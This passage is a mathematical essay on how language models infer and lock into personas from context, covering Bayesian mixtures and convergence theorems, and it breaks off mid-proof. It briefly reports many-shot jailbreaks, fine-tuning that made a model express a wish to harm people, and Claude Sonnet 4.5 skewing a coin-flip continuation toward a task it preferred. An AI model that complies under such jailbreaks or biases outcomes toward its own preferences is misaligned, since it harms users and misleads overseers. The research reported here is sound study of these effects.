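# When longer context fixes a language model in one persona

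## What does it mean for a language model to settle on a persona?

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, a surrounding program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The context is all the text the model bases its prediction on. In a chat, it includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once.

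In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of human writing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the task as working out which tokens are likely to come next, assuming that the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. Many different people wrote that text, and what comes next depends a good deal on which of them is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a sentence that begins by citing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Grammar and general knowledge don't help much in predicting the rest, so a reader has to guess what else someone who believes this is likely to believe.

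That guess works like a belief about who is producing the text, and each new sentence can revise it. A longer context provides more evidence, but whether that evidence must make the model certain of one author depends on mathematical conditions and how closely real models meet them.

Andreas demonstrated the inference with an artificial encyclopedia to which three types of author contribute equally. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists propositions that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them, with no labels showing who wrote what. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and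 36% could only have come from an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

### The mixture and its update

A persona, for this purpose, is a character or kind of author, treated as a probability distribution over text. It need not be one human being: the anonymous editors of an encyclopedia count. Give each persona $k$ a prior weight $w_k$, its share before the model reads any text, with the weights adding up to 1. Write $p_k(x_{1:n})$ for the probability that persona $k$ would produce the tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$. The mixture describes the model's own probability for that text as a weighted average:

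$$p(x_{1:n}) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x_{1:n}).$$

Bayes' rule gives each persona's share after the text. This is the posterior:

$$w_k(n) = \frac{w_k\, p_k(x_{1:n})}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(x_{1:n})}.$$

Dividing the mixture's probability for $n+1$ tokens by its probability for $n$ tokens gives the forecast for the next one:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_k w_k(n)\, p_k(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}).$$

So the forecast averages what each persona would write next, weighted by the current posterior. In this description, the model's "belief" is the list of posterior shares. The algebra does not require the network to store this list anywhere. *R$^2$A* (2026) similarly writes a model's behaviour as an integral over hidden persona states. It calls the formula a functional decomposition and does not assume separate modules behind it.

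For two personas $a$ and $b$ the awkward sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{w_a(n)}{w_b(n)} = \frac{w_a}{w_b}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_a(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})}{p_b(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})}.$$

Each token multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability under one persona to its probability under the other. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The log odds start at a value set by the prior weights, and each token adds its evidence, positive or negative. With natural logarithms, the evidence is measured in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

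Suppose a reply from a library's help desk comes from one of two writers, a courteous clerk with prior weight 0.9 or a sarcastic clerk with prior weight 0.1. The reply opens with the word "Obviously", which the courteous clerk uses to open 2% of replies and the sarcastic clerk 20%. The word therefore favours the sarcastic clerk by ten to one. The odds for the courteous clerk fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 10, and that clerk's weight falls from 90% to 47%. In logarithms, the word subtracts 2.3 nats from the initial 2.2, leaving about −0.1. Suppose also that the courteous clerk insults the reader in 1% of replies and the sarcastic clerk in 30%, whatever the opening word. Although "Obviously" is not itself an insult, it raises the probability of one from about 4% to about 16%.

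The same arithmetic applies to Andreas's encyclopedia. Suppose that the two sets of propositions do not overlap and have equal size, and that each token carries one proposition. An O-type author chooses from twice as many propositions as an A-type author, so each A proposition doubles the odds of A over O (0.69 nats) and rules out a B-type author. After five A propositions, the odds of A over O are 32 to 1. An ideal reader who names the most likely type after five propositions is wrong only when an O-type author draws all five from the same set. This happens in one O-type article in 16, or one article in 48 overall, so the ideal reader is right 97.9% of the time. Andreas's classifier did about as well. This is a toy network on toy data, and separate tests are needed to show whether large models update as Bayes' rule requires.

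### Three meanings of "locked in"

People who say that a model has locked into a persona may mean that the posterior has stopped moving, that it is approaching certainty, or that nothing anyone could write would undo it. Even in very small examples, some of these can be true while others are false.

A posterior can settle, in the sense that it stops changing, well short of certainty. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997) give an example in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*. A fair coin flip selects one of two coins for the first toss, one that lands heads two times in three and one that lands heads one time in three. Every later toss uses a fair coin. If the first toss lands heads, the posterior probability that the heads-heavy coin was selected is 2/3, and it stays there because later tosses give no information about which coin was selected. Similarly, if two characters differed only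 in how they greet a stranger, nothing after the greeting would help a reader tell which one they were reading.

Lock-in, in the strict sense, means that the posterior share of one persona tends to 1 as the text goes on. For example, in an encyclopedia article made up only of A propositions, the odds of A over O double with each proposition and reach 1,024 to 1 after ten. But if the eleventh proposition comes from the B set, the A-type author's share falls to zero at once, because an A-type author never writes one. Lock-in therefore describes where the belief goes if the same kind of text continues, and a different kind of text can still reverse it.

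A persona's share can be irreversible without being close to 1. Once an article contains a proposition from each set, only the O-type author remains possible, and no continuation can bring back the other two, because their probability is zero and further evidence can only multiply it. The 2/3 share in the coin example is also irreversible, though it is far from certainty. If every persona gives every text at least some probability, the odds stay finite, and a useful measure is how much contrary text it would take to bring them back to even. A posterior share of 0.999999 corresponds to log odds of 13.8 nats, which could be cancelled by six words that each favour a rival by ten to one, like the clerk's "Obviously". Whether a reversal is feasible therefore depends on how strongly the available words discriminate between the personas and how much text fits into the context window, at least as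 much as on how close the share is to 1.

### A fixed belief and fixed behaviour

A model can be certain of its persona and still give very different replies. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that the same person may write formally at work and casually with friends. Persona and situation together predict what someone writes. *R$^2$A* similarly distinguishes persona selection, which determines the persona that applies, from persona realization, which turns it into actions. A change of tone in a long chat is therefore weak evidence by itself that the posterior over personas has moved. A persona can even include a change of behaviour. For example, a swindler who is charming until the victim pays is still one character with one distribution over text.

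Steady behaviour can likewise sit on top of an unsettled belief. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, puts yes-or-no questions to it and finally asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user has the program generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. The answers were consistent throughout, and there was no single object behind them. (The authors add that a hidden monologue in which the chatbot writes down an object would solve the problem. The written object would then be part of the context.)

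Jackson and colleagues distinguish precisely between learning to predict as well as someone who knows the true component and identifying that component. Neither implies the other. If two components are identical, an observer can predict perfectly without ever finding out which one is producing the data. An observer can also identify the component without predicting as well as someone who knows it. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random and reveals its binary digits one by one. The observer's belief converges on the number, but each new digit is still a coin flip to the observer, while someone who knew the number would know every digit. For language models, this means that experiments on what a model writes and experiments on which persona it has inferred can give different results without either being wrong.

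### From simulators to the persona selection model

The picture of a model as a store of characters took shape in 2022, in Andreas's paper and in an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay described the trained network as a simulator and the characters in its output as simulacra. On this account, which became known as simulator theory, the network has no goals of its own beyond prediction, though the characters may appear to have many. Shanahan and colleagues took the idea into the academic literature a year later. They wrote that a dialogue agent maintains a "superposition" of all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than committing to a role in advance, and that the conversation then narrows this set. Their account concerned models that had not been further trained to act as assistants.

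Cleo Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* gave simulator theory its mixture form, in which a language model has a prior over text-generating processes and updates it on the context by Bayes' rule. Each process in Nardo's mixture is a whole simulated scene that may include several characters, so treating it as a single persona is a simplification. Nardo also conjectured in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that chatbots tend to collapse into the rebellious opposite of the character their developers wanted.

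Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude go through a second stage, post-training, which shapes a text predictor into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the picture to these systems in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and do not claim that the underlying ideas are original. Under *the persona selection model*, roughly stated, pre-training teaches a language model a distribution over personas. Post-training then acts as evidence about one of them, the Assistant, whose side of the dialogue the language model fills in. Hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted the training replies gain weight, and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, and the text of a particular conversation conditions it further. One can then predict how the system will behave by asking what the Assistant would do.

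In terms of the mixture, post-training mostly resets the prior weights, and the context then updates them to give the posterior. A strong prior on a helpful Assistant gives that persona high log odds, which contrary text has to overcome. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts contain many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, which together provide overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

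Some of their support comes from the unexpected ways that narrow training changes a model's other behavior. Researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code, and it also expressed a wish to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, said that the United States has 38 states. Both results seem less strange if one asks what sort of character would write the training examples. When the user prompts in those examples explicitly request insecure code, the broad change no longer appears, presumably because writing bad code on request is weak evidence of the writer's character.

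There is also evidence from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues cite a pattern of internal activity that controls this misbehaviour in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. *The Assistant Axis* reports a direction in the internal activity of several models that tracks how far a model is operating as its default Assistant. Pushing the activity away from that direction made the models more likely to identify as something else. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists before post-training, where it seems to represent Assistant-like human characters. They warn that current tools may find reused representations more easily than new ones, which would bias this evidence towards their view. *Story Imprinting* (2026) has since added a test that does not depend on such tools, in which fine-tuning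 on third-person stories about human characters passed those characters' traits on to the Assistant.

Anthropic's short summary of the work, *The persona selection model*, expresses less confidence about how complete the account is and whether it will hold under longer and more intensive post-training. The possibilities range from a network that is a neutral engine running the Assistant to one that has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. One experiment fits poorly with the idea of a pure text predictor. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model favours and one it disfavours, and had the model continue the message. It wrote the result that led to the favoured task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The version from before post-training was usually close to even. If something other than the personas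 shapes the output, a mixture of personas does not fully describe the model, and the posterior over personas does not fully predict its behaviour.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, suggested in a comment on the post that heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward) may instead distort the existing persona without switching to another. That would change the components of the mixture as well as their weights.

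### One distribution, many splits

Marks and colleagues list "What, precisely, is a persona?" among their unanswered questions. The mixture description shows why it is hard to answer, since a model determines the probabilities of texts but not how to divide them into components. Nardo calls this the preferred decomposition problem, by analogy with the preferred basis problem in quantum mechanics, and notes that two trivial splits are always available. One treats the whole model as a single component with weight 1. The other gives every possible text its own component, which produces that text with certainty.

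In Nardo's example, the prompt is a statement that Alice tossed a coin 100 times. Suppose the model gives every sequence of results the same small probability, except for two sequences that get extra probability. We can describe this distribution as a mixture of a fair coin and two biased ones, as a single unusual coin that is fair about 90% of the time, or as a very large collection of fixed sequences. All three descriptions give the same predictions after every toss.

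But these splits give very different answers about lock-in. With a single component, the posterior is certain before the first token and never changes. With one component per text, each token rules out every text that doesn't match it, so the posterior narrows to the text itself, which gives no information about who is writing. Saying that a model has locked into a persona therefore means little unless you also say which split you mean.

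Nardo considers a pragmatic way to choose between splits, which is to pick the one that helps people predict the model. If historians of the late Roman Republic are the best at predicting a generated dialogue between Caesar and Cicero, then it makes sense to speak of a Caesar and a Cicero in it. Nardo regards this as true but insufficient, and wants a criterion based on the model's structure.

In the 1990s, Jackson and colleagues proposed a structural criterion for splitting random processes in general into components. First, the split must be learnable, meaning that someone who watches the process for long enough comes to predict about as well as someone told which component is at work. This rules out making each text its own component. Second, each component must follow a pattern, meaning that for someone who knows the component, the early part of the sequence eventually stops affecting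 forecasts of the distant future. This rules out putting everything in one component when there is still something to learn. For a coin of unknown bias, the two conditions give exactly the natural split, with one component for each possible bias.

They prove that such a split exists, and is unique up to differences that vanish in the long run, if the process is asymptotically mixing. Loosely, this means that after enough observation, the near future must be almost independent of the far future. *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1999), the published version, describes the second condition as sufficiency for prediction. Some processes fail the mixing requirement. Their counterexample is a process that keeps introducing new coins of unknown bias, each of which recurs forever, so there is always something important left to learn.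 A serial that never stops introducing major characters might fail in the same way.

Nardo observes that a model with a finite context window, left to generate text indefinitely, is a Markov chain, because the current window alone determines the probabilities of the next one. If every token always has some positive probability, any window can eventually lead to any other, and the influence of the starting window gradually fades. If the theorem is taken literally, the only split that then meets both conditions is the trivial one, with the whole model as its single component. Personas in such a system are temporary phases, though possibly very long ones. Most conversations end long before this matters. For them, a looser standard seems more useful, under which a reader can tell the components apart within the text available, and knowing which one is at work makes most of the earlier text redundant.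 Components can meet this standard to different degrees, and it may well favour different splits for a paragraph and for a novel.

One could also look for the split that the network itself uses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed internal directions for traits such as "evil" through 17 training checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and found that they emerge early and stay stable. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct play 22 characters, from librarian to dragon, and asked it in each role whether it had written a given summary. For the most distinctive characters, the answers varied with how much better the character predicted the text than the Assistant did. G. also tried 22 other personas in place of the Assistant in this comparison, and the Assistant ranked among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.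 This looks like a likelihood ratio with the Assistant as the default alternative, though the evidence is correlational and G. did not identify the circuits responsible.

These findings favour a split into recognisable characters, with the Assistant in a special position, over an arbitrary split. They do not establish that the network uses only this split, because the researchers chose the traits and characters in advance. The network's activity can also vary by degree along a direction, which a list of separate personas does not capture.

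## When must the belief converge if one persona wrote all the text?

Suppose a reader has a fixed list of personas, one of which writes an entire text. The reader does not know which one and updates by Bayes' rule. Under fairly mild conditions, the probability the reader assigns to the true writer tends to 1 as the text gets longer. Statisticians call this posterior consistency. For a finite list, the proof requires little more than the law of large numbers, and it also shows how long convergence takes.

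### Evidence grows at the rate of the KL divergence

Let persona $a$ write the text and let $b$ be a rival. In the simplest case, the observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are independent and each persona's habits stay the same throughout. The log odds after $n$ observations are then the prior log odds plus a sum of log likelihood ratios:

$$\log\frac{w_a(n)}{w_b(n)} = \log\frac{w_a}{w_b} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_a(x_i)}{p_b(x_i)}.$$

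By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches its expected value when $a$ is writing. This expected value is the KL divergence of $b$ from $a$:

$$D(p_a\,\|\,p_b) = \sum_x p_a(x)\log\frac{p_a(x)}{p_b(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If they differ, the sum grows roughly like $n$ times the divergence, so the log odds go to infinity and $b$'s share goes to zero. This happens to every rival, so on a finite list $a$'s share tends to 1. The rival with the smallest divergence loses its share most slowly, which determines how fast $a$'s share approaches 1.

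For example, two personas might differ only in how often they open a reply with "certainly". Persona A does so 60% of the time and persona B 40%. A wrote the text but has a prior weight of 1%. Each "certainly" adds 0.405 nats (the logarithm of 1.5) to A's log odds, and any other opening subtracts the same amount. The average gain per reply is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405, or 0.081 nats. A's log odds start at −4.6 nats, so on average the odds become even after about 57 replies, and A's weight reaches 99% after about 113.

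Individual texts scatter widely around this average. The standard deviation of the log odds after $n$ replies is about 0.4 times the square root of $n$, or 4.2 nats at 113 replies. The odds still favor B at that point in about 15% of texts, and it takes about 230 replies before they favor A in 99% of texts. The belief converges despite this noise because the average grows in proportion to $n$, while the scatter grows only with the square root of $n$. The belief converges much faster if the personas differ in more ways. With ten independent habits of this strength, the odds would be even after about six replies.

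### What fails without each condition

The argument holds only if the persona that wrote the text has positive prior weight, because no evidence can raise a weight of zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the extreme case of an agent whose prior puts all its weight on one value and who can never learn any other. A small positive weight only delays convergence. Dividing A's prior weight by a thousand lowers its log weight by 6.9 nats, which takes about 85 more replies to make up.

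The text must also come from the persona. If someone else writes the replies and opens 45% of them with "certainly", each reply lowers A's log odds by about 0.04 nats on average, and the reader becomes certain that B wrote the text, although B wrote none of it. At a rate of exactly 50%, the average evidence is zero and the log odds fluctuate without converging.

Finally, the differences between the personas must add up without limit. In Jackson and colleagues' example, where two coins differ only on the first toss, the evidence stops after one observation. Differences that never quite vanish can have a similar effect if they fade fast enough. Suppose that A's and B's rates of "certainly" lie equally far above and below 50%, and that the gap between them depends on the number $m$ of the reply:

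| Gap at reply $m$ | Average evidence after 100 replies | After 10,000 replies | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.1 nats | 811 nats | unlimited |
| $0.2/\sqrt{m}$ | 0.42 nats | 0.78 nats | unlimited |
| $0.2/m$ | 0.13 nats | 0.13 nats | 0.13 nats |

With a gap of $0.2/m$, the posterior settles strictly between 0 and 1. If A starts at 1%, its share typically ends up between 0.7% and 1.9%, however long the text. With a gap of $0.2/\sqrt{m}$, the belief must eventually converge, but the average evidence takes about $5\times10^{24}$ replies to reach the required 4.6 nats, so a guarantee of convergence is of little practical use unless we also know how fast the belief converges.

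The boundary between these cases comes from a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, sets out. It applies to independent observations whose possible outcomes are the same under both personas. For each observation, define the affinity

$$\rho_m = \sum_x \sqrt{p_{a,m}(x)\,p_{b,m}(x)},$$

which is 1 if the two distributions are identical and smaller the less they overlap. If the product of all the affinities is zero, an infinite text identifies its writer with certainty. If the product is positive, the likelihood ratio settles at a finite, positive value and some doubt always remains. There is no intermediate case. The reason is that, when $a$ writes, the average square root of $b$'s likelihood ratio over $a$ equals the product of the affinities so far. If that product goes to zero, the ratio must go to zero too.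 For A and B, the product is positive exactly when the squares of the gaps have a finite sum.

A belief that settles early can also settle on the wrong source. In one of QuantEcon's examples, the $m$-th observation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for one source and on $2/m$ for the other. When the second source produces the data, the total evidence for it averages 3.3 nats with a standard deviation of 2.6. A reader who starts from even odds will therefore end up favouring the wrong source in about 10% of cases, and more data will not correct this.

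### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

In 1949 Joseph Doob outlined a proof of a much more general result, which also covers infinite collections of personas. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The theorem assumes that a persona $\theta$ is drawn at random from the prior and that observations are then drawn independently from that persona's distribution $P_\theta$. Apart from technical requirements, it needs only identifiability, which means that different personas have different distributions. The posterior is then consistent for every persona in some set with total prior probability 1. This means that if any persona in the set writes the text, the posterior share of every neighbourhood of that persona, however small, tends to 1 with probability 1.

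The proof relies on martingales, which are quantities whose expected next value equals their present value. From the reader's own point of view, a posterior share is a martingale, because a reader who expected the next word to raise it should already have raised it. A martingale that stays between fixed bounds converges, and a posterior share stays between 0 and 1, so the share of any group of personas converges to what the reader would believe after the whole infinite text. From that text the reader could learn how often each kind of observation occurs. Those frequencies determine the distribution, and by identifiability the distribution determines the persona. The limit is therefore 1 if the group contains the persona that wrote the text, and 0 otherwise. Most of Miller's proof is the technical step of showing that a measurable function can recover the persona from the data.

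The theorem covers only "almost every" persona. The exceptions have total prior probability zero, but the theorem does not identify them, which *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) describes as a major drawback. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, notes that the true distribution generally also has prior probability zero, so it could be one of the exceptions. Miller accepts that the theorem can't show whether the belief converges at any given point, but argues that a well-chosen prior makes the exceptional set very small in many practical models. In infinite-dimensional models, that set can be large.

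This clause makes no difference if the list of personas is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered even if the list never ends. A persona with positive prior weight can't belong to a set whose total weight is zero, so Doob's theorem covers every persona to which the reader gives any weight. For a persona with zero weight, the belief could not converge anyway. A countable list can include every persona that a finite description can single out, because there are only countably many finite descriptions.

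Strict lock-in is impossible if the personas form a continuum and the prior spreads smoothly over them. For example, if the rate of "certainly" can be any number between 0 and 1, no single rate has positive weight, so the share of the exact rate 0.6 stays at zero. The belief still gathers around 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 after 100 replies and 0.005 after 10,000. For most purposes this is as good as certainty, although the two cases differ under Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of forecasts.

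### Schwartz's condition for a particular source

Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 removes the "almost every" clause by asking more of the prior. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, sets it beside Doob's. Let $P_0$ be the source of the independent observations and let $U$ be a neighbourhood of it. Schwartz's theorem has two requirements:

- There must be a sequence of statistical tests that tells $P_0$ apart from everything outside $U$. As the number of observations grows, the probability of wrongly rejecting $P_0$ must go to zero, and so must the largest probability of wrongly accepting it when the true source lies outside $U$.
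- For every $\delta > 0$, the prior must give positive probability to the set of distributions whose KL divergence from $P_0$ is less than $\delta$.

The posterior share of $U$ then tends to 1 with probability 1 when $P_0$ is the source.

*Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) explains how the two requirements work together. The posterior share of the distributions outside $U$ is a fraction. The numerator adds up the likelihood ratios of those distributions against $P_0$, weighted by the prior, and the denominator does the same for all distributions. The tests make the numerator shrink exponentially. The requirement on the prior keeps the denominator from shrinking at any exponential rate, however slow, so the fraction goes to zero.

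A persona with positive prior weight always meets the KL requirement on the prior, because its divergence from itself is zero. If it has infinitely many rivals, however, there may be no tests that work against all of them at once. Positive weight still guarantees that the belief converges, but it no longer guarantees the exponential speed of the finite case. Choi and Ramamoorthi show this with an example. They start with a prior that meets the KL requirement but whose posterior fails to converge to a particular source. They then mix it half and half with a prior that puts all its weight on that source. By Doob's theorem the posterior now converges, but it can't do so exponentially fast.

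Schwartz's requirement on the prior is sufficient but not necessary. In Kleijn's counterexample, each source produces numbers in an interval of length 1, and only the interval's position is unknown. The KL divergence between sources at any two different positions is infinite, so no prior can meet the requirement. The posterior is still consistent, because a number eventually falls outside any wrong interval and rules it out.

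### Text in which each part depends on what came before

Doob and Schwartz assumed independent observations, but a sentence depends heavily on the sentences before it. The odds form of Bayes' rule still holds, with each token's probability conditioned on the text so far. But the law of large numbers may not apply, and the divergence between the personas' distributions for a single observation may no longer be the right measure of evidence.

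For example, suppose two personas both open half of their replies with "certainly", but one repeats its previous choice of opening 60% of the time and the other 40%. A single reply on its own has the same distribution under both personas, so the KL divergence is zero. But each pair of consecutive replies shows whether the writer repeated the opening, which yields 0.081 nats on average, as in the original example.

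Shalizi therefore replaces the divergence per observation with the KL divergence rate, which for a rival $b$ to the true source $a$ is

$$h(b) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{E}_a\!\left[\log\frac{p_a(x_{1:n})}{p_b(x_{1:n})}\right].$$

The log likelihood ratio per observation must also converge to this rate on almost every text. This condition replaces the law of large numbers. If the writer is on a finite list and every rival has a positive rate, the rivals' shares then shrink roughly like $e^{-nh}$. Infinite families need further conditions relating the prior to the process that generates the data.

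It is easy to check that the differences add up when the sources are ergodic, which roughly means that each source's long-run frequencies are the same in almost every text it produces. Shalizi notes that two ergodic sources are either identical or have no typical infinite text in common, so two different ergodic personas can always be told apart eventually. This result doesn't apply to the personas with fading differences, because their habits change as the text goes on.

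Choi and Ramamoorthi give a general criterion that does not require independence. The posterior is consistent for almost every persona exactly when each persona can be assigned its own set of infinite texts, with no overlap between sets, so that its text falls in that set with probability 1. In other words, a reader must be able to tell from the infinite text who wrote it. For a countable list of personas, checking each pair is enough. Their example of failure is a regression in which each observation equals an unknown slope times a known number $x_i$, plus normal noise, and the squares of the $x_i$ have a finite sum. If $x_i = 1/i$ and the reader's prior for the slope is normal with standard deviation 1, infinitely many observations reduce that standard deviation only to 0.61.

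Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) apply this kind of reasoning to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their setting, a hidden "concept", analogous to a persona, governs each pre-training document. The documents come from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and determines the next token's probabilities. A prompt lists separate examples that share one concept, such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Real biographies rarely jump from a nationality to another person's name, so the joins between examples are improbable under the pre-training distribution and may favour the wrong concept.

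Their distinguishability condition requires the evidence inside each example to outweigh this distortion. For an example of $k$ tokens, a true concept $\theta^*$ and every rival $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side is the average evidence from the $k$ tokens, and the right side bounds the errors at the start of each example and at the delimiter between examples. If each token gave 0.05 nats and the errors came to 0.3 nats, examples would need more than six tokens. Xie and colleagues also assume that the true concept is in the prior, that the prior covers the whole family, and that the model fits its pre-training distribution exactly. The model's most likely answer then becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Any rivals that fail the condition must be close to the true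 concept, and the bound on the extra error shrinks as the examples get longer.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents from five such concepts. The networks' accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five other concepts absent from the training data, as one would expect for concepts with no prior weight.

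### How often a false persona looks right

Even if the belief must converge, the evidence can point the wrong way for a while. Jean Ville's inequality of 1939 limits how often this happens. Let $a$ write the text and let $L_n$ be the likelihood ratio of a false persona $b$ to $a$ after $n$ tokens. Then

$$P_a\big(L_n \ge K \text{ for some } n\big) \le \frac{1}{K}.$$

To prove the bound, note that the ratio starts at 1 and each token $x$ multiplies it by $p_b(x)/p_a(x)$, where both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. When $a$ is writing, the average of this factor is $\sum_x p_a(x)\,p_b(x)/p_a(x)$, which is at most 1, so the ratio doesn't rise on average. This is still true if we stop updating the ratio once it reaches $K$, so its average after any fixed number of tokens is at most 1. The texts in which it has reached $K$ contribute at least $K$ times their probability to this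 average, so their probability is at most $1/K$. Letting the number of tokens grow without limit gives the bound for the whole text.

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts the inequality in terms of gambling. In a sequence of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. The bound does not need independent observations, and it covers every length at once, so the reader may check the odds after each token. It also holds for all the rivals together, so the probability that the writer's share ever falls to $1/K$ of its prior weight is at most $1/K$, no matter how many rivals there are.

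In the original 60/40 example with A writing, B's likelihood ratio reaches 20 once the other openings outnumber "certainly" by eight. This happens in 3.9% of texts, while the bound is 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) accounts exactly for the gap between the true frequency and the bound. Here the whole gap comes from overshoot, because the eighth step takes the ratio past 20 to 25.6. When length is limited, texts that have not yet crossed the threshold also contribute to the gap. In one of the paper's examples, the true rate is 50% and the false hypothesis is that it is 60%. The ratio for the false hypothesis reaches 20 within 150 observations only 2.95% of the time. If the rate is actually 60%, the ratio does so 64% of the time.

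*Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) states a conditional form of the inequality that applies after the reader has become confident. If there are two personas and the odds have reached 99 to 1 in favour of the true writer, the probability that that writer's later text ever brings the odds back to even is at most 1 in 99. The bound no longer applies if someone else takes over the writing.

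*The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) shows how the rare misleading texts distort a forecast. Its model has two regimes that generate zeros and ones, one by strict alternation and the other by tossing a fair coin. If the reader assigns the alternating regime a posterior probability of $\pi$, the forecast gives the token that would continue the alternation a probability of $(1+\pi)/2$. When the text actually comes from the coin, the correct probability is one half, so even an ideal reader is overconfident whenever the text so far could also have come from the alternating regime.

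In Corielli's model the regime can switch between tokens. If it stays fixed, each regime is a persona. Suppose the coin persona and the alternating persona have equal prior weight, both choose the first token at random, and the coin produces 010101. Each of the five alternations doubles the odds in favour of the alternating persona, so they reach 32 to 1. The reader now gives that persona a 97% share and expects the next token to be 0 with 98.5% probability. The entropy of the reader's prediction is 0.11 bits, while the true entropy of a coin toss is 1 bit. The chance of a coin alternating five times in a row is 1 in 32, which is exactly Ville's bound for these odds.

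Corielli calls this "false authority" and stresses that the reader calculates correctly. The forecast is well calibrated over all texts that begin with this pattern, since 32 out of 33 of them come from the alternating persona. It is wrong only for the one in 33 that comes from the coin.

An outside signal pointing to the coin can correct the reader, but Corielli shows that it reverses the odds only if its probability of being right exceeds the alternating regime's current share, which is 97% here. A signal that is right 90% of the time would still leave the alternating persona at 78%. More text is a better remedy when the persona is fixed, because the coin takes only two more tokens on average to break the pattern, and one break rules out the alternating persona for good. If the regime can switch, the alternating one may return after the break, and a later run of alternating tokens can mislead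 the reader again.

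## When do two readers of the same text come to predict alike?

A reader can forecast a text well without knowing who is writing it. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two readers who start from different beliefs and read the same text come to expect the same future, as long as one of them gives some probability to everything the other considers possible. The theorem concerns only their forecasts, and it doesn't require the text to consist of independent observations or the readers to think in terms of personas.

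### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two readers' probability distributions over infinite texts. $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ if every event that has probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. An event here is anything that the whole infinite text determines, such as "infinitely many replies open with 'certainly'". After $n$ tokens each reader has a forecast of everything still to come. The total variation distance between the two forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event $A$:

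$$d_n = \sup_A \big|P(A\mid x_{1:n}) - Q(A\mid x_{1:n})\big|.$$

In QuantEcon's statement of the theorem, if $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, then $d_n$ tends to 0 with $Q$-probability 1. Both distributions must be countably additive, which means that the probabilities of countably many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability of their union. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) gives an example of beliefs that satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms of rational preference but are not countably additive, and for which the theorem's conclusion fails.

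The proof follows the likelihood ratio $Z_n = Q(x_{1:n})/P(x_{1:n})$. When the text comes from $P$, this ratio is a martingale. Absolute continuity adds that there is a final ratio $Z$, which depends on the whole infinite text, and that $Z_n$ is always $P$'s expectation of $Z$ given the first $n$ tokens. It follows that $Z_n$ converges to $Z$. A short calculation then expresses the distance in terms of the two:

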